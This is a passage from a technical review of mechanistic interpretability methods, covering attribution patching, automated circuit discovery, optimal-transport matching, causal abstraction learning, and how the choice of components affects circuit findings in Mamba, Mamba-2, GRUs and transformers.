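Large searches also turn up false leads, because researchers measure each effect on a limited sample of prompts and some channels will look important by chance. If a test wrongly flags 1% of the channels that have no effect, a sweep of 327,680 channels could produce more than 3,000 false positives. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. It proposes uncertainty estimates that stay valid however long the search continues.

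### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with one calculation. The gradient of the output score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. A researcher can therefore estimate the effect of a patch as

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) · gradient at the base activation

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation in the graph. Kramár and colleagues then actually patch the highest-scoring activations, which removes the false positives.

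Misses are harder to deal with, and one cause is saturation. If an activation enters a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and is 6 in the base run and −6 in the source run, patching it lowers the sigmoid's output from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Attention weights saturate in this way. Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. Their fix is specific to attention, but a GRU's gates are sigmoids, so a researcher who found them in the program could presumably treat them the same way.

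Cancellation also causes misses. If an activation raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, its true effect is 1. An estimate that exaggerates the indirect part by a quarter gives 5 − 5 = 0, and the activation looks irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer and assumes that each layer adds its own contribution to a residual stream. To check for remaining misses, they patch random groups of low-scoring activations and see whether the output changes, which assumes much less. They say their formalism extends easily to other kinds of model, but they ran all their experiments on transformers.

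Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a small number of real patches to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so the researchers patch a sample of activations and shift every other estimate by the median error. This lowered the total error by up to 26% for the same amount of computing. Across many prompts of one task, each component's error tends to recur. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task. Researchers could learn new corrections for a new architecture by patching that network, but these experiments also used only transformers, so it is unknown whether the errors would be as regular there.

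Better estimates do not solve the problem of redundancy. A backup head may do very little until something disables the heads it replaces, so it would rank low even with a perfect estimate of its individual effect.

### Pruning the graph automatically

Automated circuit discovery tests connections instead of single components. The best-known algorithm, ACDC, comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the computational graph. At each node, it replaces the value on one incoming connection with the value it has on a different model input, then measures how much the model's output changes. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The connections that remain form the circuit.

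ACDC recovered most of several circuits that people had found by hand. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits it with rediscovering complete circuits, which is more than the original paper claims. The method doesn't require attention, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a working circuit in Mamba with similar tools. But a person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the score and the size of the nodes. The order of the tests can also affect the result. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can remove the one it tests first without changing the answer, and then report only the other.

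The circuits it returns also depend on the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that circuits found for individual prompts of the name task fall into families, which suggests that part of the variation reflects differences between sentence templates. Researchers usually choose among circuits by faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is disabled. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and found that, among circuits of equal size from the same method, faithfulness sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one. A researcher studying a transformer might notice that the top-ranked circuit contains implausible heads, but one studying an unfamiliar architecture may have no such clue.

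*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces some of this sampling with proof, using neural network verification to guarantee that a circuit holds across a continuous range of inputs or patched values. Such a guarantee would be valuable for a new architecture, although it does not show what the circuit computes.

### Matching variables to places

Researchers who already have an algorithm in mind can narrow the search by comparing effects. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation for one place in the network at a time, so searching every layer requires training again at each one. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) avoids most of that training.

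One of PLOT's test networks is a GRU with a state of 16 numbers, which adds two 4-bit numbers by reading one bit of each at every step. The algorithm's variables are the carries. For 1 + 1, changing the first carry from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 2 to 0, which flips only one of the five output bits. PLOT records such changes over many pairs of inputs, which gives each carry a characteristic pattern of effects. It then swaps activations at each candidate place in the network and records that place's pattern in the same way.

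Optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, pairs the carries with the places whose effects are most similar to theirs. The search starts with large candidates, such as whole layers or time steps, and divides only the most promising ones into smaller parts. Researchers can swap those parts directly or run DAS on them.

| Network and task | Searching every place with DAS | With PLOT |
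|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network, hierarchical equality | 0.997 in 184 seconds | 0.993 in 4 seconds, swapping neurons directly |
| GRU, 4-bit addition | 0.991 in 55 seconds | 0.991 in 15 seconds, followed by DAS |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 0.896 in 510 minutes | 0.875 in 25 minutes, followed by DAS |

The scores are interchange intervention accuracies. The GRU result is encouraging because that network has no attention, though PLOT had only four time steps to choose from. On Gemma, a transformer, the entire drop in accuracy came from one variable, the position of the correct option, whose score fell from 0.92 to 0.88. Much of the speedup was also possible without optimal transport. A method that learns which principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) to swap scored 0.857 on Gemma in 15 minutes.

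PLOT still needs a finished algorithm and a list of candidate places. If researchers don't propose the right algorithm, the matching step will still pair the variables of a wrong one with candidate places, and a low score on new inputs may be the only sign of the error.

### Learning the algorithm from the activations

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to remove the need for a proposed algorithm. They assume that all influence between neurons passes through a small number of hidden factors, each of which takes input from some neurons and influences later ones. Their method jointly fits the factors and their connections to the recorded activations.

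They prove that if the network has this structure, the high-level model built from these factors is a causal abstraction of it. Recovering the right factors requires further assumptions. Each factor must have at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that it alone influences. The researcher must also know the number of factors in advance.

On artificial systems that met these conditions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when some of the mechanisms were linear. Randomly mixed factors still scored about 0.6 to 0.7 in the reported comparisons, so the improvement is smaller than 0.83 suggests. The researchers also trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, which a person would do by checking divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a scale of dependence from 0 to 1,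 the learned factors scored 0.72 with such concepts and 0.07 with irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. Divisibility by 2 was by far the clearest match. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, and the networks may have used some other method that works for numbers up to a million.

Saulus and colleagues did not intervene on the learned factors to see whether the networks' answers changed as predicted, so their evidence is closer to what probing provides than to what patching provides. Someone also had to think of divisibility by 2 before recognising it in a factor. Mamba-2.8b has more than 3,000 times as many channels as these networks have hidden neurons.

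### Hypotheses from the task

A task can suggest what a network must compute, whatever its architecture. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network that plays well probably has to plan, and a plan has to represent the direction each box will move.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested this idea on a network with three convolutional layers that run three times for each move. The researchers used hard puzzles that a greedy player can't solve to train linear probes that predict the future moves of the player and boxes from the network's state. They then used the probes' directions to edit the plan in that state. The network's behaviour also suggests planning, since *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that giving it extra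 time to compute, by showing it the first position ten times, raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

The architecture still helped the researchers. A convolutional network can keep its activations in a grid that matches the puzzle, so they knew where to look for information about each square. To explain how the network builds its plans, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* analyses the convolutional kernels, the small sets of weights that combine information from neighbouring squares. The task suggested which variables to look for, but the researchers worked out the details of the algorithm by studying parts specific to this design.

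A task is also a poor source of hypotheses when people don't know how to solve it. Saulus and colleagues point out that people can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but they can't do so for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

### Carrying a known direction to another model

Researchers could also start from something they have already found in a transformer. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from the first model's residual stream to the second's. They used the map to transfer the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the first model, then tested whether adding it made the second model refuse harmless requests.

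With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the direction carried over from the first model had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random directions had at most 1% of the effect. Model size made little difference, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter model worked in a 70-billion-parameter one. But a map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2% of the effect, so researchers need to know what kind of text the direction responds to.

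None of this shows that directions carry over to a new architecture, because all 11 models in the main experiments are transformers, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Researchers also need to know where in the network to apply the direction. Applying it halfway through worked for nearly every model, but in Qwen2.5-72B the model's own refusal direction had no effect there at any strength and worked only when applied three quarters of the way through. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits, and a direction for refusal is a much smaller hypothesis than an algorithm.

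Carrying the refusal direction over to the second model doesn't save work, because the same 32 prompts are enough to find one there directly. Carrying helped more with a direction that picks out correct answers to science questions. The carried direction recovered 88% of the gain from the second model's own direction, whereas a direction built from the second model's unlabelled activations gave no improvement.

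*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes of representation keep a whole set of variables intact. When each variable of an algorithm occupies its own block of numbers, any reversible change within a block keeps the variables intact. So does moving the numbers around, provided researchers track which numbers belong to which variable. The paper proves that any other reversible change breaks at least one possible abstraction. A map between two architectures could therefore predict activations well and still mix variables that an intervention needs to keep apart. The paper's only experiment was small and used artificial data.

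### Translating activations into text

Another option is to train a model to describe activations in words. Anthropic has done this for its Claude models with what it calls natural language autoencoders. If such a tool described an activation as "the amount is above the lower limit", a researcher would have a variable to test and a place to test it, without having studied the architecture. Patching could then show whether the network uses that variable.

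For a new architecture, researchers would have to train a translator on that network's activations and decide which ones to translate. The translator could also produce plausible guesses from whatever the activation reveals about the prompt. As a control, another language model could guess the network's intermediate steps from the prompt alone. If its guesses passed patching tests as often as the translator's descriptions did, reading the activations would have added little.

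### What would show that these sources are enough

A direct test would give two teams the same unfamiliar network. One team would also receive a diagram of the architecture and an account of how similar designs work. The other would receive only an unlabelled computational graph, a description of the task, automated search tools, directions from transformers and a translator trained on the network. Researchers would compare how many hypotheses each team tested, and how much computing it used, before it found one that correctly predicted the effects of new interventions. If the second team needed ten times as many attempts but was right as often, computing power could replace architectural knowledge. If it accepted more wrong algorithms, extra computing would not make up for the missing knowledge.

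AI systems could produce many hypotheses for either team, but well-known circuits are a bad test of whether they can. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the name circuit in GPT-2 small by listing the heads reported in published work. It attributes that work to Anthropic, although the original study came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. Such an answer shows that the model remembers the literature, which wouldn't help with a network that nobody has studied. The test network should therefore be new and contain something that the task doesn't suggest, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

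An easier first step would be to use a linear map to transfer a sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b to Mamba-2.8b, then try to steer Mamba's output with it. Both models have a residual stream, so success would be weak evidence that the method works on more unusual designs. But if the transferred direction failed where Mamba's own sentiment direction worked, linear maps between models would look much less useful as a source of hypotheses outside transformers.

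## How the choice of component changes the conclusion

The choice of components to test can change the conclusion, even if researchers carry out every intervention correctly. This has happened with small models trained to recall pairs of tokens and with Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba.

### Associative recall in seven architectures

In associative recall, a model reads a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give that key's value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models of seven architectures on this task, with 32 pairs in each text and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They then used patching to find where each model joins a key to its value.

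The source input was the original text. The base input was the same text with the important key, here the first C, replaced so that the final C had no match. They restored the residual stream between the two layers one token at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

| Token where restoring brings back the answer | What the first layer has done |
|---|---|
| The key (the first C) | Nothing useful yet, so the second layer must fetch the information from the key |
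| The value (3) | Moved information about the key to the value, where the second layer can find it |
| The query (the final C) | Already brought the answer to the end of the text |

A model that stores the key at the value uses induction, the mechanism of induction heads in transformers. Arora and colleagues call the other two patterns direct retrieval. The next table gives the percent probability of the right answer for the widest models, whose vectors have 256 numbers.

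| Architecture | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The remaining two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, never learned the task. Patching shows an unusually clear difference among those that did. Attention and Based use induction, while in Mamba the answer is already present at the query before the second layer begins.

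If Mamba completes the task in one layer, a model with only one layer should also succeed, which can be tested without patching. A one-layer Mamba scored 96.25%, compared with 91.25% for two layers, while one-layer versions of attention and Based failed.

### What the test between layers missed

"Direct retrieval" describes where the answer appears, but not how a single layer produces it. Arora and colleagues suspected that Mamba's short convolution, which normally spans four tokens, was responsible, so they trained versions with narrower convolutions. Mamba could learn the task when the convolution covered at least two tokens, but scored near zero when it covered only the current token or when they removed it.

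They then patched inside the block, restoring the convolution's output at one token at a time. In nine of the ten Mamba models that performed well enough to test, restoring the first layer's convolution at the next key recovered the answer. In the example, the next key after "C 3" is F. The convolution at F reaches back over 3 and C, so it can put the pair into a single vector, which the state-space step then stores and later retrieves.

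So Mamba also works in two steps. It first joins the key and value, then looks up the pair. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction after all. This requires a looser definition of induction than usual, because Mamba stores the pair at the next key instead of at the value.

Patching between layers gave a correct result, which the one-layer models confirmed, but it was incomplete because restoring a layer's input can only reveal what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Based puts its convolution and its linear attention (a form of attention that takes less compute) in separate layers, so a patch between them includes the intermediate result. Mamba puts both steps in one block, so the intermediate result never appears between layers. A researcher who patched only between layers would have reported two different algorithms, even though much of the difference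 is in how the designers grouped the operations into layers.

Researchers still dispute how much Mamba depends on the convolution. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, note that other researchers recovered much of Mamba's recall without it by tuning the learning rate. They tested this on one-layer models with states of equal size. At a fixed learning rate, adding a convolution raised the accuracy of a small Mamba-2 from 0.15 to 0.59, and that of a gated version of DeltaNet from 0.52 to 0.98. With tuning, the gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without a convolution, but Mamba-2 never got above 0.17. The convolution therefore seems to matter a great deal for Mamba-2, at least at this tiny scale, while for other designs much of its apparent importance comes from the training settings. Patching a trained model can't show whether the architecture requires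 a component or whether training merely happened to produce a model that relies on it.

### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, each value comes straight after its key, so a model can pair them by position. In ordinary language, the distance between related words varies. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", for example, a model has to connect "John" with "chicken". Arora and colleagues built a second task, Associative Treecall, to capture this variation. A random grammar generates strings in which some symbols are the parents of others, at varying distances, and the model has to name a symbol's parent.

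Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, even though a convolution with a fixed reach ought to be poorly suited to this task. Patching between the layers split the architectures much as before. Restoring the value worked for attention and Based, and also for BaseConv, which can learn this task. Restoring the key or the query worked for the rest.

Removing Mamba's convolution destroyed its performance on associative recall but, surprisingly, not on Treecall, where the widest model still scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Its mechanism had also changed, because restoring the value now recovered most of the answer. This version of Mamba had therefore learned induction across two layers, much as attention does. Someone who had concluded from associative recall that Mamba joins its pairs inside the convolution would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong component.

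Arora and colleagues also held out a fifth of the possible pairs from training. Attention's accuracy fell from 95.6% on familiar pairs to 68.1% on new ones, but the patching results were largely the same on both, so each mechanism was a stable property of the trained model. Induction didn't generalise better than direct retrieval. Choosing the right component is harder in a language model, because all of these models are small and trained on artificial data, where each task has one correct answer and the researchers know which token holds it.

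### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their work concerns a part of Mamba called the selection gate, written Δ, which is separate from the gate that multiplies a block's output. In simplified form, the state changes at each token by the rule

new state = e^(Δ × A) × old state + Δ × B × input

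where A is negative and B controls what the token writes. A large Δ therefore favours the new token, and a Δ of 0 leaves the state unchanged.

In the original Mamba, which Jiang and Zhang call Mamba-1, every channel has its own Δ. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, which are unrelated to attention heads, and all the channels in a head share one Δ. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has 80 heads in each of its 64 layers, or 5,120 in total.

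Many heads have an unusually large Δ at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers, where heads put much of their attention on the first token. These heads might form the circuit that handles boundaries.

They picked out heads whose Δ signal rose past a threshold on the opening marker but on no other class of token they tested. In the largest Mamba-2, this gave 254 specialists. They then chose the 254 heads with the highest activations. The two sets had 13 heads in common, about as many as two random sets of that size would share.

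To compare the sets, they removed each set's output and measured the rise in the model's loss, in nats. A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the right token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7. The table gives this rise minus the rise from removing random heads, so a negative number means that removing the set did less damage than removing random heads.

| Model and tokens predicted | Specialists | High-activation heads | Specialists without the shared heads | High-activation heads without the shared heads |
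|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Ablating either full set has a large effect in every row, so a researcher who had found only one of them could have concluded that its heads were the circuit.

The case for two separate circuits looks weaker in the right-hand columns than the small overlap suggests. With the shared heads excluded, both sets still matter only for newlines in the larger model. At the start of a text in that model, the 13 shared heads account for almost all of the high-activation set's effect. The table does show that neither way of choosing heads is reliable, because the specialists leave out important heads in the smaller model and the high-activation heads leave out important ones in the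 larger model.

These experiments also test only whether each set is necessary, not whether either is sufficient on its own. The two sets could therefore be interchangeable copies, two parts of one mechanism, or different mechanisms that both affect the same tokens.

### The signal that selected the heads hardly matters

Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the specialists matter because of the Δ signal used to identify them. They kept the heads and test tokens the same and varied only which component they altered. The table shows the total rise in loss, first for the start of a text and then for newlines.

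| Model | Δ signal set to zero | Δ signal set to its median | Output removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 / 0.93 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 1.15 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 3.03 | 1.87 / 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 / −0.08 | 0.09 / −0.03 | 1.49 / 3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 1.73 / 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, changing the signal moves the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the same heads' output raises it by about 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A rise of 0.16 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 15%, and a rise of 7.3 divides it by nearly 1,500. The heads are therefore important, but the signal that drew attention to them accounts for little of their effect on the loss.

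Mamba-1 looks very different in the first column, but "set to zero" is a different operation in that model. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 both compute Δ by adding a learned bias to a signal from the current token and passing the sum through softplus, a smooth function that keeps the result positive. Suppose the signal is 2 and the bias is −1, so that Δ is softplus(1), or about 1.31. In Mamba-1 the intervention sets the finished Δ to 0, and the token writes nothing. In Mamba-2 it sets only the signal to 0. The bias remains, so Δ is softplus(−1), or about 0.31, and the head keeps writing at a constant rate.

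Jiang and Zhang point this out themselves. With the milder median intervention, the effect at the start of a text is 0.30 and 0.39 nats in Mamba-1, against 0.09 and 0.03 in Mamba-2. A gap remains, but much of the difference in the first column may come from the harsher operation. Another of their interventions, which sets the output gate to one, has the same problem. In Mamba-2 it makes the multiplier exactly 1, but in Mamba-1 it acts before a non-linear function, so the multiplier is about 0.73. A researcher who ran the same script on both architectures and compared the numbers would easily miss this mismatch.

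The selection gate does matter in Mamba-2. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, followed by a phone book with hundreds of entries, or 150 for the weaker model. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry made the models far more accurate. The researchers then ran the prompt without that word and patched in the gate values from the run that had it, only at the ten digits of the target number. This raised accuracy nearly to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse patch lowered accuracy, and scaling the gates at those ten tokens up or down took it close to 100% or close to zero.

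The two findings are compatible because the interventions differ in almost every respect. Jiang and Zhang changed about 5% of the heads in the 2.7B model and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. Yarden and colleagues changed the gates in every layer, at ten tokens chosen because they held the answer, and measured retrieval. Neither result settles whether the selection gate as a whole matters, because that depends on the heads, tokens and task being tested.

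### Mamba-1 channels, attention heads and a retrieval test

Jiang and Zhang think the shared gate explains why the specialists are a poor guide in Mamba-2. A Mamba-1 channel can specialise in one kind of boundary because it has its own Δ. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share a single Δ, so the handling of any one boundary is spread over many heads that also do other things.

In the larger Mamba-2 models, 27% to 35% of heads respond to exactly two classes of token, and only 5% to 8% respond to the opening marker alone. To test whether coarser units alone could produce this pattern, researchers grouped the channels of Mamba-1 at random into bundles of up to 64. The shares stayed at about 30% each, so bundling alone doesn't reproduce the Mamba-2 pattern. The models also differ in training data and state size, which could also explain the difference.

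They ran a similar analysis on four Pythia transformers, choosing attention heads that give the opening marker more than 10% of their attention. Removing these heads also did more damage than removing others, by 2.22 nats in Pythia-1.4B, and few heads responded to exactly two classes. But between 15% and 97% of the heads in each middle and later layer meet this threshold. It is much less selective than the "specialist" label in Mamba-2, so the comparison is rough.

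Jiang and Zhang also tested retrieval by hiding a fact in a 1,024-token text and asking for it at the end. The largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models each retrieved it in all 30 trials, and still did so when a random set of units, equal in number to the specialists, was removed. Without the specialists, they failed every trial. The specialists therefore matter well beyond the handling of boundaries, which further complicates the contrast.

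The researchers then removed non-specialist units with equally strong signals. Mamba-2 still retrieved almost perfectly, which suggests that its specialists have a particular role in retrieval. Mamba-1 failed every trial. On this task, Mamba-1 is the model with more than one critical set of units, although the signature and the circuit were supposed to coincide in its channels. Whether a set of components looks unique can therefore depend on the task as well as the architecture.

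### Whether heads and layers were ever natural units

There is good evidence that heads and layers were never natural units in transformers, so a defender of these methods could answer that little is lost when an architecture lacks them.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up a network's weights without using its attention heads as units. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. They use training to find a sum in which, for any given input, all but a few of these matrices can be removed in any combination with almost no change to the output. An adversarial search finds the combinations whose removal is most likely to change the output.

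The researchers applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. One of its heads looks like a typical previous-token head, with most of its attention on the token just before. But the behaviour comes from one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, both of which extend across several heads. When the researchers removed the interaction between the two, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been high. Patching only the head that looks typical would have shown a real effect but missed the computation in the other heads.

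In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of tiny heads to replace each attention layer, with only a few active at each token. About a quarter of the units they found were spread over several of the original heads. They also cite an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them.

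The two methods suggest different amounts of spreading across heads. In the layer they examined, Bushnaq and colleagues found that every piece of the query and key weights was spread across multiple heads, though they call weight size alone weak evidence. If about three quarters of the units in the other study each belong mainly to one head, heads are a rough but useful starting point.

Circuits in transformers are also not unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits that an automatic search extracted from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words of different frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits from three searches on the same kind of words shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet they worked equally well on each other's test data. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to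 recover nearly all of the performance.

The level of analysis changed the score here too. The researchers first kept only the connections common to all five conditions, then repeated the test with every outgoing connection from the same components. This raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B. A circuit can therefore seem nearly complete when judged by its heads but still be missing many important connections.

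The reply is right that transformers have no privileged set of parts, but losing the familiar ones can still make interpretation harder, because researchers already know many of the ways they can misinterpret heads. In the copying study, previous-token heads and induction heads were mostly in the shared core, which helped the researchers recognise one known mechanism behind many different circuits.

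Some remedies for misleading units may carry over to new architectures. Bushnaq and colleagues write that methods like theirs apply readily to any architecture, since every network has parameters. If so, researchers could use the method to find the units instead of relying on the ones the designers chose. But the demonstrations they describe are on transformers and toy models, and to interpret the pieces in attention layers, they worked out how queries and keys combine into attention scores. Interpreting the pieces in a state-space step would require an equivalent analysis.

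The copying study also tested whether circuits that looked different did different things, by running each circuit on inputs from the other conditions. This test requires no knowledge of attention. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore distinguish two mechanisms from two versions of the same mechanism. Nobody has run it on the two sets of Mamba-2 heads, where it would help show whether they perform the same function.

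### An inexpensive check

As a precaution, Jiang and Zhang suggest that anyone who has located a circuit with a single probe should find a second set of components with a different kind of probe, then ablate the components that only one of the probes found. This took two extra ablation runs in their experiments. A proper baseline takes more compute, since they compared each result with 30 random sets, but still much less than a search over combinations of components.

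If intervening on either leftover group does clearly more damage than intervening on random components, the other probe's list was incomplete. This holds for any architecture, even if no one understands what the components do, so the comparison is a good way for a team studying an unknown design to catch an overconfident claim early.

If neither leftover group seems to matter when removed alone, the result is harder to interpret, because the shared components may be the whole circuit or each group may be compensating for the loss of the other. Removing both groups together would help distinguish these cases. Jiang and Zhang found an interaction of this kind when they removed the specialists along with the heads that respond to two classes. In the larger Mamba-2, removing both worsened performance on newlines by 9.36 nats, while the separate effects added up to 6.63. Even if removing both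 groups has no effect, a third probe could still find important components that the first two missed.

The check also assumes that the chosen unit is the right one. Jiang and Zhang's two probes both rank whole heads, so a disagreement between them could not reveal that the important division lies inside a head. Similarly, comparing two lists of layers would not have revealed the role of Mamba's convolution. Researchers can test the choice of unit by splitting the components and repeating the experiment one level down, as Arora and colleagues did, to see whether the explanation changes. For an unfamiliar architecture, nobody can say in advance how many levels this will take.

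Researchers also have to think of two different probes. Jiang and Zhang could build theirs because they knew that Mamba has a selection gate and what it does. A team with only an unlabelled graph could rank components by activation size and again by gradient estimates of their effects, since neither ranking requires such knowledge. But both rankings might miss the same components, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

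From their explanation, Jiang and Zhang predict that a probe's top units will be a poor guide where a network controls many channels with one gate, and a better guide where each channel has its own. A researcher can find a shared gate by checking the code for a single computed number that multiplies many others. The prediction rests on a few models from one family so far, but testing it on a new architecture would take little work.

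## The assumption that information is stored in linear subspaces

Distributed alignment search (DAS) relies on the linear representation hypothesis and looks for variables only in linear subspaces, so it can find nothing even when a researcher has chosen the right component. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks store some concepts as directions or linear subspaces, from a strong version, that they store every concept this way. There is ample evidence for the weak version, but the paper gives a counterexample to the strong version in small gated recurrent units (GRUs).

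### A recurrent network on which DAS failed

Each GRU learned to read up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols, followed by a marker, and then output the same tokens in order. During output, it received each token it had just produced as its next input. All the information the network keeps about the sequence has to be in its state when the sequence ends, so the researchers intervened on that vector. They trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

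The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. Suppose the base sequence is X, d, Y, c and the source is b, 4, a, 1. Replacing the base's values in the subspaces for the first and third positions with the source's values should make the network output b, d, a, c. The test used a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which of the rotated coordinates belong to which position.

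When this failed on the smaller networks, they tested whether each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output as input could use such pairs to find the token that follows the one it has just produced. The third hypothesis was that the network marks a token's position by magnitude instead of direction. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the expected output.

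| Size of the state | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs of tokens | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At sizes 48 and 64, both linear hypotheses fail completely, although these networks do the task almost as well as the large ones. To check whether DAS can work on such small states, Csordás and colleagues trained control networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. DAS worked on those, so the failure has to do with how the original networks store the sequence.

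### Storing position as magnitude

A small invented example shows how this kind of storage works. Suppose the only symbols are A and B, and the state has two numbers. The network represents A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). It multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, and adds up the results. The sequence B, A, B gives

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

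To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the larger number, which is B. It then receives B as input and can subtract 1 × (0, 1), which leaves (0.1, 0.01). Now A has the larger number, so the network outputs A. Subtracting 0.1 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), so the last token is B. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

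Changing the second token from A to B means adding 0.1 × ((0, 1) − (1, 0)), or (−0.1, 0.1), to the state. The state becomes (0, 1.11), and the network outputs B, B, B. Swapping coordinates cannot make this change, however the state is rotated first. Along any axis, changing a token from A to B moves the state by a fixed amount times the scale of the token's position. If changing the second token moves the state along an axis, changing the first moves it ten times as far, so swapping that coordinate copies information about all three tokens together.

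For the real networks, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. The intervention adds the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by

scale for position j = g × γ^j + β × j + b

where g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each channel and the exponential term does most of the work. With γ and β both fixed at 1, accuracy was only 21%.

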